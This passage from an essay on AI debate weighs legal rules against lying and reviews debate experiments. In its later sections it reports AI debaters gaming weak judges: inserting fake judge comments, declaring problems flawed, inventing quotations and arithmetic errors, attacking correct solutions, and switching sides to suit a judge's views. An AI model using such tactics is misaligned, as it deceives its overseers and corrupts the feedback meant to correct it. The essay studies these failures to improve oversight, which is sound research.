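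The section therefore works best against people with good claims who are tempted to inflate them a little. It has less effect on people like the claimant in *Walkden v Drayton Manor Park* (2021), who sought £1.5 million for injuries that the trial judge valued at £17,600 (Gatehouse Chambers, *Fundamental Dishonesty Update September 2021*, 2021). They have little to forfeit, so the deterrent has to come from the threat of contempt proceedings or a large bill for costs.

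The Act doesn't define "fundamental". In *LOCOG v Sinfield* (2018), a volunteer at the London Olympics broke his arm and used false invoices to claim the cost of a gardener he had employed for years before the accident. The High Court dismissed his whole claim. It held that dishonesty is fundamental if it substantially affects how the claimant presents the case, in a way that could significantly harm the defendant. It also held that losing the honest damages is not in itself a substantial injustice, since that happens in every such dismissal.

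*Fundamental dishonesty in personal injury claims* (2025), an overview by another law firm, Hill Dickinson, says that claimants rarely succeed with the substantial injustice exception. In *Williams-Henry v Associated British Ports* (2024), a woman suffered a brain injury when she fell from a pier. The High Court valued her claim at almost £600,000 but dismissed it because she had lied about the effects of the injury. Judges sometimes reject accusations of fundamental dishonesty, as the High Court did in *Cullen v Henniker-Major* (reported by LexisNexis in November 2024), a case about a delayed cancer diagnosis.

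Defendants have a strong reason to accuse claimants of dishonesty. Injury claimants who lose usually don't have to pay the defendant's costs, but LexisNexis explains that a finding of fundamental dishonesty removes this protection. An accusation can save the defendant money even if the claim would have failed without it. *How does honesty or lack of it affect an injury claim*, from the claimant firm Anthony Gold, says that insurers and the National Health Service are making such accusations more often. DWF notes that there were calls on the section's tenth anniversary to repeal it or restrict the accusations. Each firm represents one side of this dispute.

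An honest claimant who loses on this issue may find it hard to appeal. Appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings that depend on whether the trial judge believed someone, although people are generally poor at telling from demeanour who is lying.

There is little evidence about whether section 57 has reduced lying. A trade press headline, Claims Media's *Fundamental dishonesty findings reach 500* (2019), gives a count of findings, but like the count of fake citations, it doesn't show whether the penalty deters. A better test would compare the change in exaggeration in injury claims after the section took effect in April 2015 with the change in claims it doesn't cover. Researchers would need to detect exaggeration without relying on what defendants chose to allege.

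### A lie that made no difference

In January 2010, seawater flooded the engine room of the cargo ship *DC Merwestone* and ruined the engine. The insurers were slow to pay. Chris Kornet, who worked for the ship's managers, told the insurers' solicitors that an alarm had sounded at about noon, but that the crew couldn't investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. He believed this, but he falsely said the crew had told him. He hoped to speed up payment and keep attention off the ship's condition.

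The policy covered the damage whether or not the alarm had sounded, so the lie was irrelevant to what the insurers owed. The trial judge still held, with regret, that the owners had lost their claim of about €3.24 million because of the lie. In *Versloot*, the UK Supreme Court reversed this decision by four votes to one.

English insurance law had long barred any payment on a fraudulently exaggerated claim, and the justices all accepted that rule. If someone loses eight stamps and claims for ten, he gets nothing. If he were still paid for the eight, he would gain if the fraud worked and lose nothing if it failed.

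Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, said this reasoning doesn't apply to a "collateral lie", one that turns out not to affect what the insurer owes, because the liar gets only what he was already entitled to. Lord Hughes added that an exposed liar still faces other consequences. Courts stop believing him and may make him pay costs, his insurer will probably cancel the policy, and other insurers may refuse him or charge him more.

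Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the majority was judging the lie with hindsight. People usually tell such lies because they fear their claim is weak. Most claims settle without a trial, so if the lie works, nobody finds out whether the claim was good. If it fails, the claimant can carry on and try another lie.

Suppose a shipowner thinks his claim has a 70% chance of succeeding honestly and a 90% chance with an unexposed lie. If exposure returns him to 70%, he gains by lying unless exposure is certain. If exposure forfeits the claim, an exposure rate above 22% deters him. The majority answers that exposure also harms him in other ways. If the claim survives exposure and insurers expose one such lie in five, that other harm must be equivalent to losing more than 80% of the claim to deter him.

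Mance has the better argument about incentives, because without the threat of losing the whole case, the other consequences of being caught would have to be very severe to deter lying. But neither side had much evidence. Toulson pointed out that nobody knew how often people lie in support of valid claims or how they respond to different penalties. He doubted that the ruling would encourage anyone to start lying. Sumption acknowledged that courts can rarely measure such effects and rely on moral values and "judicial instincts about the motivation of rational beings".

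The caught-lie rule resembles Mance's position, and it will sometimes punish the debater with the right answer. A debater in Kornet's place would lose even though its main answer was right, and the judge would accept the wrong one. Designers could instead follow the majority and punish only lies that affect the answer, but that rule is harder for a weak judge to apply. The justices knew that Kornet's lie was irrelevant because a full trial had established why the ship flooded. The judge in an AI debate usually has to decide without knowing the right answer, and a debater caught lying will probably claim that the lie didn't matter.

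### Dismissal for perjury in American civil cases

American judges have no general equivalent of section 57, but they have an inherent power to dismiss a lawsuit when a party abuses the court's process. In *Aoude v. Mobil Oil* (1989), the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over a petrol station franchise because the plaintiff had attached a fabricated purchase agreement to his complaint. In *Rivera v. Drake* (2014), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a prisoner's suit because he had lied under oath about having used the prison's complaints system before suing. That lie concerned whether he could sue, not what had happened to him in prison.

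Dismissal is at the judge's discretion, and many courts require clear and convincing evidence of the fraud, a higher standard than section 57's "more likely than not". Appeals courts have reversed judges who dismissed cases too readily. In *Jacob v. Henderson* (2003), a Florida trial judge dismissed an injury claim after comparing the claimant's sworn account of her limitations with surveillance video. The appeals court sent the case back because the video didn't clearly prove fraud, so a jury should decide whether she had exaggerated.

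It is often hard to tell an exaggeration from an honest description. Someone with a bad back may say "I can't lift anything heavy" and then be filmed carrying a suitcase on a good day. A jury that sees the video can reduce the damages a little, but a judge applying a forfeiture rule must either allow the whole claim or dismiss all of it.

### Inconsistencies in asylum claims

United States asylum law is a hard case because applicants often have little evidence besides their own account. They must show a well-founded fear of persecution, but few people fleeing arrest can bring police records. An immigration judge may grant asylum on the applicant's testimony alone if it is credible, persuasive and specific enough.

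Before 2005, several federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, allowed an immigration judge to disbelieve an asylum applicant over an inconsistency only if it went to the heart of the claim. The REAL ID Act of 2005 removed this requirement, so judges may now consider any inconsistency, inaccuracy or falsehood. They may also consider the applicant's demeanour and compare the testimony with the applicant's earlier unsworn statements, such as answers to a border officer.

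Suppose a woman tells a border officer that police held her for three days, and two years later tells a judge it was four. The length of her detention may not affect whether she qualifies for asylum, but the judge may count the discrepancy against everything she says.

The Act requires judges to consider all the circumstances, so one inconsistency doesn't automatically defeat a claim. Appeals courts have also insisted that judges not rely on trivial slips. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), the Seventh Circuit criticised an immigration judge for failing to distinguish material lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. Under a separate rule, an applicant who knowingly fabricates a material part of an asylum claim after being warned of the consequences can permanently lose eligibility for almost all immigration benefits.

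Honest people's accounts often change, even when they describe something important. For *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, between three and 32 weeks apart. All of them already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had no obvious reason to lie. Discrepancies between the interviews were common, more so in peripheral details than in central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies grew with the time between interviews. Asylum hearings often take place years after the applicant's first interview.

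The study was small, and the researchers couldn't check which version was right. It still suggests that the REAL ID Act lets judges rely on the details that honest people are most likely to change.

Confidence doesn't make a memory reliable either. Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, not consistency, characterizes flashbulb memories*, asked 54 students on the day after the September 11 attacks to describe how they had heard the news and to describe a recent everyday event. When the researchers questioned them again up to 32 weeks later, the two kinds of memory had become inconsistent at about the same rate, but the students remained more confident about their memories of hearing the news. An applicant who insists she clearly remembers being held for four days may be sincerely mistaken.

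Asylum decisions also depend heavily on which judge hears the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. Judges differ about more than credibility, so these figures don't measure how often judges wrongly find that an applicant lied. But with a gap this wide, some judges were very likely often wrong.

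### The cost of punishing honest people

The earlier condition for deterrence assumed that a judge never mistakes an honest speaker for a liar. Let *f* be the probability that the judge does, because of a false accusation or an innocent inconsistency. As before, *u* is the chance that an unexposed lie wins, *d* is the exposure rate and *F* is the penalty beyond losing, measured in wins. *h* is now the chance that an honest argument wins when the judge doesn't make this mistake.

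An honest speaker now has an expected payoff of (1 − *f*)*h* − *fF*, and the liar's is still (1 − *d*)*u* − *dF*. Honesty pays better when:

*d* > (*u* − *h* + *f*(*h* + *F*))/(*u* + *F*)

In this example, the speaker with a weak case wins 10% of the time by arguing honestly and 60% of the time with an unexposed lie. The table shows what happens if judges wrongly find 5% of honest speakers to be liars.

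| Extra penalty *F* | Exposure rate needed, no honest speakers punished | Exposure rate needed, 5% punished | Honest speaker's expected payoff, 5% punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.155 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −2.405 |

With a penalty of 5, the required exposure rate rises from 9% to about 13%, and the honest speaker loses on average. A larger penalty *F* increases that loss. It also lowers the required rate towards *f*, the share of honest speakers punished, but never below it. If judges punish 5% of honest speakers and no more than 5% of liars, no penalty is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

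Real people can also choose not to sue. An honest claimant with a 10% chance of winning has a negative expected payoff from suing once the penalty exceeds 1.9. With a 50% chance of winning, that threshold rises to 9.5. If the penalty is 5 and claimants can choose not to sue, an exposure rate above 11% is enough to deter the liar, but the honest claimant with a weak case doesn't sue either. The number of lies would fall, and the rule might look successful if no one counted the honest claims it deterred.

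A high risk of being disbelieved may not deter people from applying for asylum, because returning home could be worse. A careful liar with a rehearsed story may also look more consistent than a traumatised person telling the truth.

As with judgments based on demeanour, most of the people punished may be honest. Suppose 8% of 1,000 injury claimants are dishonest, as insurers said might be true of road traffic claims. If defendants accused everyone, and the courts caught half of the liars but wrongly condemned 5% of the honest claimants, the courts would dismiss the claims of 40 liars and 46 honest people. Defendants don't accuse everyone, and they presumably choose cases with some evidence of dishonesty, so the real share of honest people among those punished is probably much lower. It would rise if defendants accused claimants routinely.

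### What this means for severe penalties in debate

Adding a heavy penalty to the caught-lie rule can make up for opponents rarely exposing lies only if judges almost never accept a false accusation. In the earlier example, an honest debater makes 20 statements, each with a 2% chance of a false accusation that the judge believes, so *f* is 33%. With a penalty of 5, opponents would have to expose more than 39% of lies before a debater with a weak case would do better by being honest, compared with 9% if judges made no such mistakes.

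A larger penalty can also raise *f*, because in a zero-sum debate the accuser gains what the accused loses and so has more reason to make false accusations. One partial remedy is to deduct points from the accused without awarding them to the accuser, but the debate is then no longer zero-sum, and some of the theory built on that assumption no longer applies. Another is to penalize failed accusations, although this would also discourage accurate accusations that are hard to prove.

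If debaters can decline to answer for a score of zero, a severe penalty may also teach them to decline whenever they are unlikely to win honestly. That is useful when they don't know the answer, but harmful when they know it and expect the judge to mistake a correct explanation for a lie, since those are some of the questions people most need help with.

Requiring stronger proof before imposing the penalty is often better than increasing the penalty. The next table compares two standards of proof for a debater who again has a weak case and faces a penalty of 5. The exposure and error rates are invented.

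| Standard of proof | Lies exposed | Honest debaters punished | Liar's expected payoff | Honest debater's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 20% | 5% | −0.52 | −0.155 |
| Clear and convincing | 12% | 1% | −0.072 | 0.049 |

Under the stricter standard, the judge catches fewer liars, but honesty is still the better strategy and now has a positive payoff. Its advantage over lying is smaller than under the lower standard, though, and if the exposure rate fell from 12% to 9%, lying would again be the better strategy.

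A designer could also separate the two consequences, as asylum law does at least on paper. An unexplained inconsistency would make the judge trust a debater less, but the extra penalty would apply only to a lie the opponent had clearly proved. To set that standard of proof, the designer would have to measure both how often judges catch liars and how often they accept accusations against debaters known to be honest and correct.

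## Whether AI debaters become honest when exposure costs them the round

How often judges catch liars or accept false accusations depends on how they react when one debater points out a flaw in the other's argument. Experiments with AI debaters since 2023 mostly report a simpler measure, how often the judge picks the right answer. A few also show what judges found convincing and what debaters learned from winning and losing.

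### Judges and exposed flaws

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text. Michael and colleagues set no separate penalty for being caught lying. They scored debaters only on the probability the judge gave their answer, so an exposed lie lowered a debater's score only by lowering that probability.

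Without a rule about lies, a judge weighs both arguments as a whole, so presentation may count for a lot. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four manipulative styles: padding the case with extra detail, using legal and technical jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to the facts that side had presented at the start. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the original story, and chose which suspect was guilty.

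The side that spoke first won 67% of the votes when it used a manipulative style and 50% when its opponent did. On average, a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four styles seemed to help, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect.

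Liu and colleagues told the debaters not to invent facts, so the opponent had no invented fact to expose. The opponent couldn't expose the manipulative style either, because the researchers added it by rewriting one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered a version of the argument that the judge never saw. The experiment shows how much a manipulative style helps a debater when nobody points it out.

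Judges' explanations give a little evidence about what happens when they notice a flaw. Eight judges who explained their verdict on a manipulated debate had relied on an inconsistency, and only two of them chose the manipulated side. Of the other 188 who gave explanations, 119 (63%) chose that side.

Eight people are far too few to support a conclusion. If each had a 63% chance of choosing the manipulated side, two or fewer would do so about 3% of the time. But Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of reason, so one was more likely to stand out by chance. All eight people were also judging the easiest of the four stories. Because the category includes contradictions in a suspect's account, some of these judges may have noticed a suspect's contradiction rather than a debater's.

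A larger group of 88 judges correctly identified which side was using a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. But they were no better at finding the culprit. About half of each group got it right. The researchers had given the styles to the right and wrong sides equally often, so rejecting the manipulative side didn't help a judge find the culprit.

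Judges also saw manipulation where there was none. Of the judges who read an unaltered debate, 49% reported biased arguing, compared with 55% of those who read a manipulated one. If judges relied on these impressions to apply the caught-lie rule to misleading style, they would punish plain speakers almost as often as manipulative ones.

The side accusing the real culprit won about half of the votes. Speaking order mattered more than style, as that side won 63% when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. These debates do not support the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they were a hard test because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each story found most suspicious.

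### When an opponent helps the judge

People did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. For each subject, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Other people heard from a single AI adviser, which defended either the true or the false statement. Several language models also judged the debates.

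| Judge | What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Reading a debate clearly improved people's judgments, while hearing a single adviser made no significant difference. However, the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. Afterwards, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the adviser group, but with roughly a hundred people in each, that difference could be chance.

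Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B got much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, but the drop was not statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the subject in its instructions, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. In both cases, its answers matched the belief it had been given slightly more often after it read both sides, so a refutation that contradicted its instructions rarely succeeded.

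*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In the experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings tested of a debating model with a weaker judge.

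In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In one of these, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection when it should have checked it.

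Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed about the same. This is close to a rise in the exposure rate, but the errors the critic exposed may not have been lies, because nobody established whether the first model believed its solutions. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

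Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because both conditions failed together, the experiments can't show which one matters more. The critics also weren't trained to win. They could agree with a solution, and they mostly erred by not objecting to wrong ones.

### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters on the results of their debates. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn more reward without doing the task better.

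The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems similar to those in a competition for strong high school students. One round of training worked like this:

1. Alice, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, wrote a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. It voted eight times.
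4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob got the remainder. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.
5. Training updated the one model that played both parts. The judge stayed the same throughout.

For comparison, the researchers also trained one version of Alice with the same judge but no Bob, and another with a program that checked her final answer against the known one. They used the known answers as a reward only in that last version, and otherwise only to measure how well training was working. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

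Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, these fake comments appeared about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. She still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the same tricks. The table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems outside her training set.

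| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading her solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Program checking her final answer | 77.3% |

Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and a perfect check of the final answer. The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed high. When developers train a model on questions without known answers, they can't tell when its accuracy peaks and stop training at that point.

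The researchers don't fully understand why the critic helped, but they suspect it kept Alice learning mathematics for longer before she turned to persuasion. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Getting the right answer then raises Alice's expected reward by 60 points. If she finds wording that gets 80% of her wrong solutions accepted, the right answer raises it by only 10 points, so training would do little to improve her mathematics. A critic who makes that wording less effective preserves more of the extra reward for getting the right answer.

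The exposure rate may also rise because the opponent learns too. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no better than having no critic, so Bob's adapting to her seems to matter. But Bob stopped improving against Alice after roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice stopped improving after about 40%.

Irving and colleagues worried that honest debaters would forget how to refute lies and then lose to a new liar. Kenton and colleagues tested each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob and saw no clear sign of such a cycle. The test could miss a slow cycle, though Alice's steady accuracy is also evidence against one.

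### Debaters told to give wrong answers

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, jumping to answers that her working didn't support and sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of debaters who had never received it.

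This roughly matches the aim of the 2018 proposal, because Alice, the debater instructed to mislead, stopped when misleading reduced her reward. But she also stopped when there was no critic, so the judge's verdicts were enough to make her abandon the instruction. Having Bob as a critic mostly prevented her from later learning to fool the judge, as she did without him.

Alice also had a good alternative to obeying, because she was free to defend the right answer, which usually won. A debater who can't work out the right answer, or whose judge doesn't recognise it, has less to gain from giving up a lie.

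Alice's dishonesty was also mild, because only a sentence in the prompt gave her a reason to favor wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues left the harder case, a model that learned to deceive during earlier training, for future work.

### Critics that learned to make false accusations

The reward that made Alice give up wrong answers also taught Bob to attack her correct solutions. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Versions of Bob instructed to make the strongest case against her ended up behaving the same way.

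Some of Bob's objections were fair, such as pointing out a step that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but Bob didn't need a majority to gain from them. If Alice was right and he said so, he could expect almost nothing, whereas a quibble that won a single vote earned him 0.125.

When Alice is right, Bob is in the same position as a debater assigned to the wrong side. He has nothing true to say that would help him win, so only near-certain exposure would deter him from making a false objection. Once Alice is right about three quarters of the time, Bob is in this position in about three quarters of the debates, and the share grows as she becomes more accurate.

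If draws were allowed, Bob could agree with Alice without losing. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but found that debate then worked no better than training without a critic.

Bob behaved much worse with a weaker judge, which often believed his false claims. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off the reasoning it does before answering and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. In runs where the researchers also instructed him to mislead the judge, he invented arithmetic errors too.

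So training removed Alice's instruction to deceive but left Bob's in place, because Alice usually lost when she gave a wrong answer, while Bob often won by inventing an error.

In these debates Bob also spoke last, so Alice had no chance to point out that a quotation was fake. When the researchers let her reply, the weak judge focused more on the mathematics, and its verdicts matched the truth better. Alice's accuracy rose nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. She also started using capital letters and accusing Bob. With the stronger judge, adding a reply made no difference.

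Fake quotations should be easy to stop. In Michael and colleagues' debates, genuine quotations were highlighted, so the judge could see which words came from the story. A similar check could compare every quotation in Bob's critique with Alice's solution before the judge reads it. A false claim of an arithmetic error is harder to stop because somebody has to redo the calculation.

The experiment also had no caught-lie rule. The judge decided only whether Alice's final answer was right, so if it was wrong, Bob could still win even after the judge spotted a fake quotation from him. Under the caught-lie rule he would have lost, but a judge who believes invented errors might also apply the rule to Alice.

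Alice's accuracy still improved about as much when Bob was told to mislead. One possible reason is that right answers still won more often than wrong ones. Suppose again that the judge would accept 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and that Bob's invented objections overturn 30% of the acceptances in each group. Alice then wins 63% of the time with a right answer and 21% with a wrong one. An honest solution is more likely to lose than before, but getting the answer right still raises her chance of winning by 42 percentage points. If the invented objections worked mainly against right answers, for example because Bob had no real objections to raise there, the gap would be smaller and might disappear.

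### Limits on the critic's length

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in some way.

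The 150-word limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge with a long critique, but it may also prevent him from exposing a real flaw, because a subtle mistake may take more words to explain. OpenAI's physics debates had a similar problem, as short arguments left little room for definitions.

Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the known answers. He learned to classify her solutions accurately when rewarded for judging them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. A model that can learn to recognise wrong answers may therefore still have a low exposure rate if it can't convince the judge.

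### Judges with predictable errors

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model that solved the problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team restricted how much the model could reason. Even so, in both studies the debater giving answers improved and the critic learned to make bad objections. The studies differ mainly in whether the judge could withstand those objections, and the weakened judge at Google DeepMind often couldn't.

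According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) shows that systematic errors by a judge could let a dishonest debater win.

A judge's systematic errors do more damage than random ones because a debater can learn to cause them. Suppose a judge is wrong in 10% of debates. If the mistakes are random, a debater can do little to bring them about. But if the judge is wrong whenever a critique contains a fake quotation, and 10% of critiques contain one, a debater that discovers this can cause a mistake whenever it wants by including a fake quotation.

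Asking the same judge eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, averages out the judge's random mistakes but not the systematic ones. A panel of different judges may do better, because one judge may catch what another misses. If seven judges are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 13% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 30% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

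Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. Panels of seven copies of one model were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that drew on several models, but lowered it slightly in the panels of copies, from 51% to 48%.

The discussions also show that outnumbered judges can abandon a correct answer. On panels of three copies, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 26% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. On mixed panels of three, the rates were 19% and 26%, but with panels this small the reversal could be due to chance.

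Among people, a simple majority vote without discussion worked well. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% afterwards, and discussing the case added nothing to what people had learned from it.

These results support using varied judges, but no debater had trained against the panels. Training a debater to win over a mixed panel would reward arguments that exploit mistakes its members share. Language models may share many mistakes, because developers train them on similar text.

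### Arguing against one's own view

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, models were more persuasive when defending their own opinions, which the researchers took as support for the central claim. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to favour the same side of a question no matter which models were debating, and it chose that side about 85% of the time when both sides spoke simultaneously. The researchers concluded that its prior beliefs probably influenced its decisions substantially.

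If the judge often shares the debaters' opinions, debaters will win more often when they defend those opinions, even if they argue equally well for both sides. Suppose a judge shares a debater's view on 70% of questions and always votes for the side it already agreed with. The debater will then win 70% of the time when it argues for its own view and 30% of the time when it argues against it.

The advantage also appeared when a model advised the judge without an opponent, so in that setting it can't have come from insincere claims being easy to refute. The advantage could still mean that models argue worse for views they don't hold, but the study's second AI judge preferred those arguments. The study therefore provides little support for the central claim.

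The 2018 proposal for AI debate lets debaters choose their answers, partly so that both can defend the one they believe. Carro and colleagues gave models a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer, but they rarely switched without the description. So letting debaters choose their answers doesn't ensure sincerity if they can guess what the judge already thinks.

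### Fewer wrong answers, fewer lies and honesty outside debate

Debate training could make a model's answers more accurate, make it lie less during debates, or make it honest even when it has no opponent. Training could achieve one of these without the others. A model can reach the right answer through a step it knows is false, or give a wrong answer it believes. It can also stop lying in debates because the opponent would catch it, but still lie to a user who can't detect the lie.

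Kenton and colleagues measured only the accuracy of Alice's final answers. They scored her first solution to unfamiliar problems, before Bob had said anything, which resembles how the 2018 proposal would use a trained debater. But the problems were of the same kind she had trained on. The researchers say debate may behave differently on value judgments and tasks with ambiguous answers, since a judge may find it harder there to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

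The researchers didn't count lies, but they read some of what the debaters wrote, partly with automated help, and found mixed evidence about honesty. With a critic present, Alice didn't learn the deceptive tactic of impersonating the judge. Bob, however, learned to dispute correct solutions and, when the judge was weak, to invent quotations. Because the same model played both parts, it may have told more lies in total while its answers became more accurate.

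To count lies, researchers would also need evidence of what the model believed. In these experiments, both debaters reasoned privately before writing what the judge saw. Researchers could look for cases where a debater accepts a solution in its private reasoning but attacks it in its public critique. This would separate many deliberate false accusations from honest mistakes, though it would probably miss some lies because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

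None of these experiments tested whether debate training makes a model more honest elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues list the effect on deception and scheming as future work. Researchers could ask the trained model to repair a program and report whether it ran all the safety tests, while they secretly keep a complete log. They could then compare its reports with those of the same model trained without a critic. They could also vary whether the models have reason to think anyone will check.

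They should also test the model as a reviewer, because the training taught it both to solve problems and to attack solutions. When a user asks it to check a correct proof, its job is much closer to Bob's than to Alice's.
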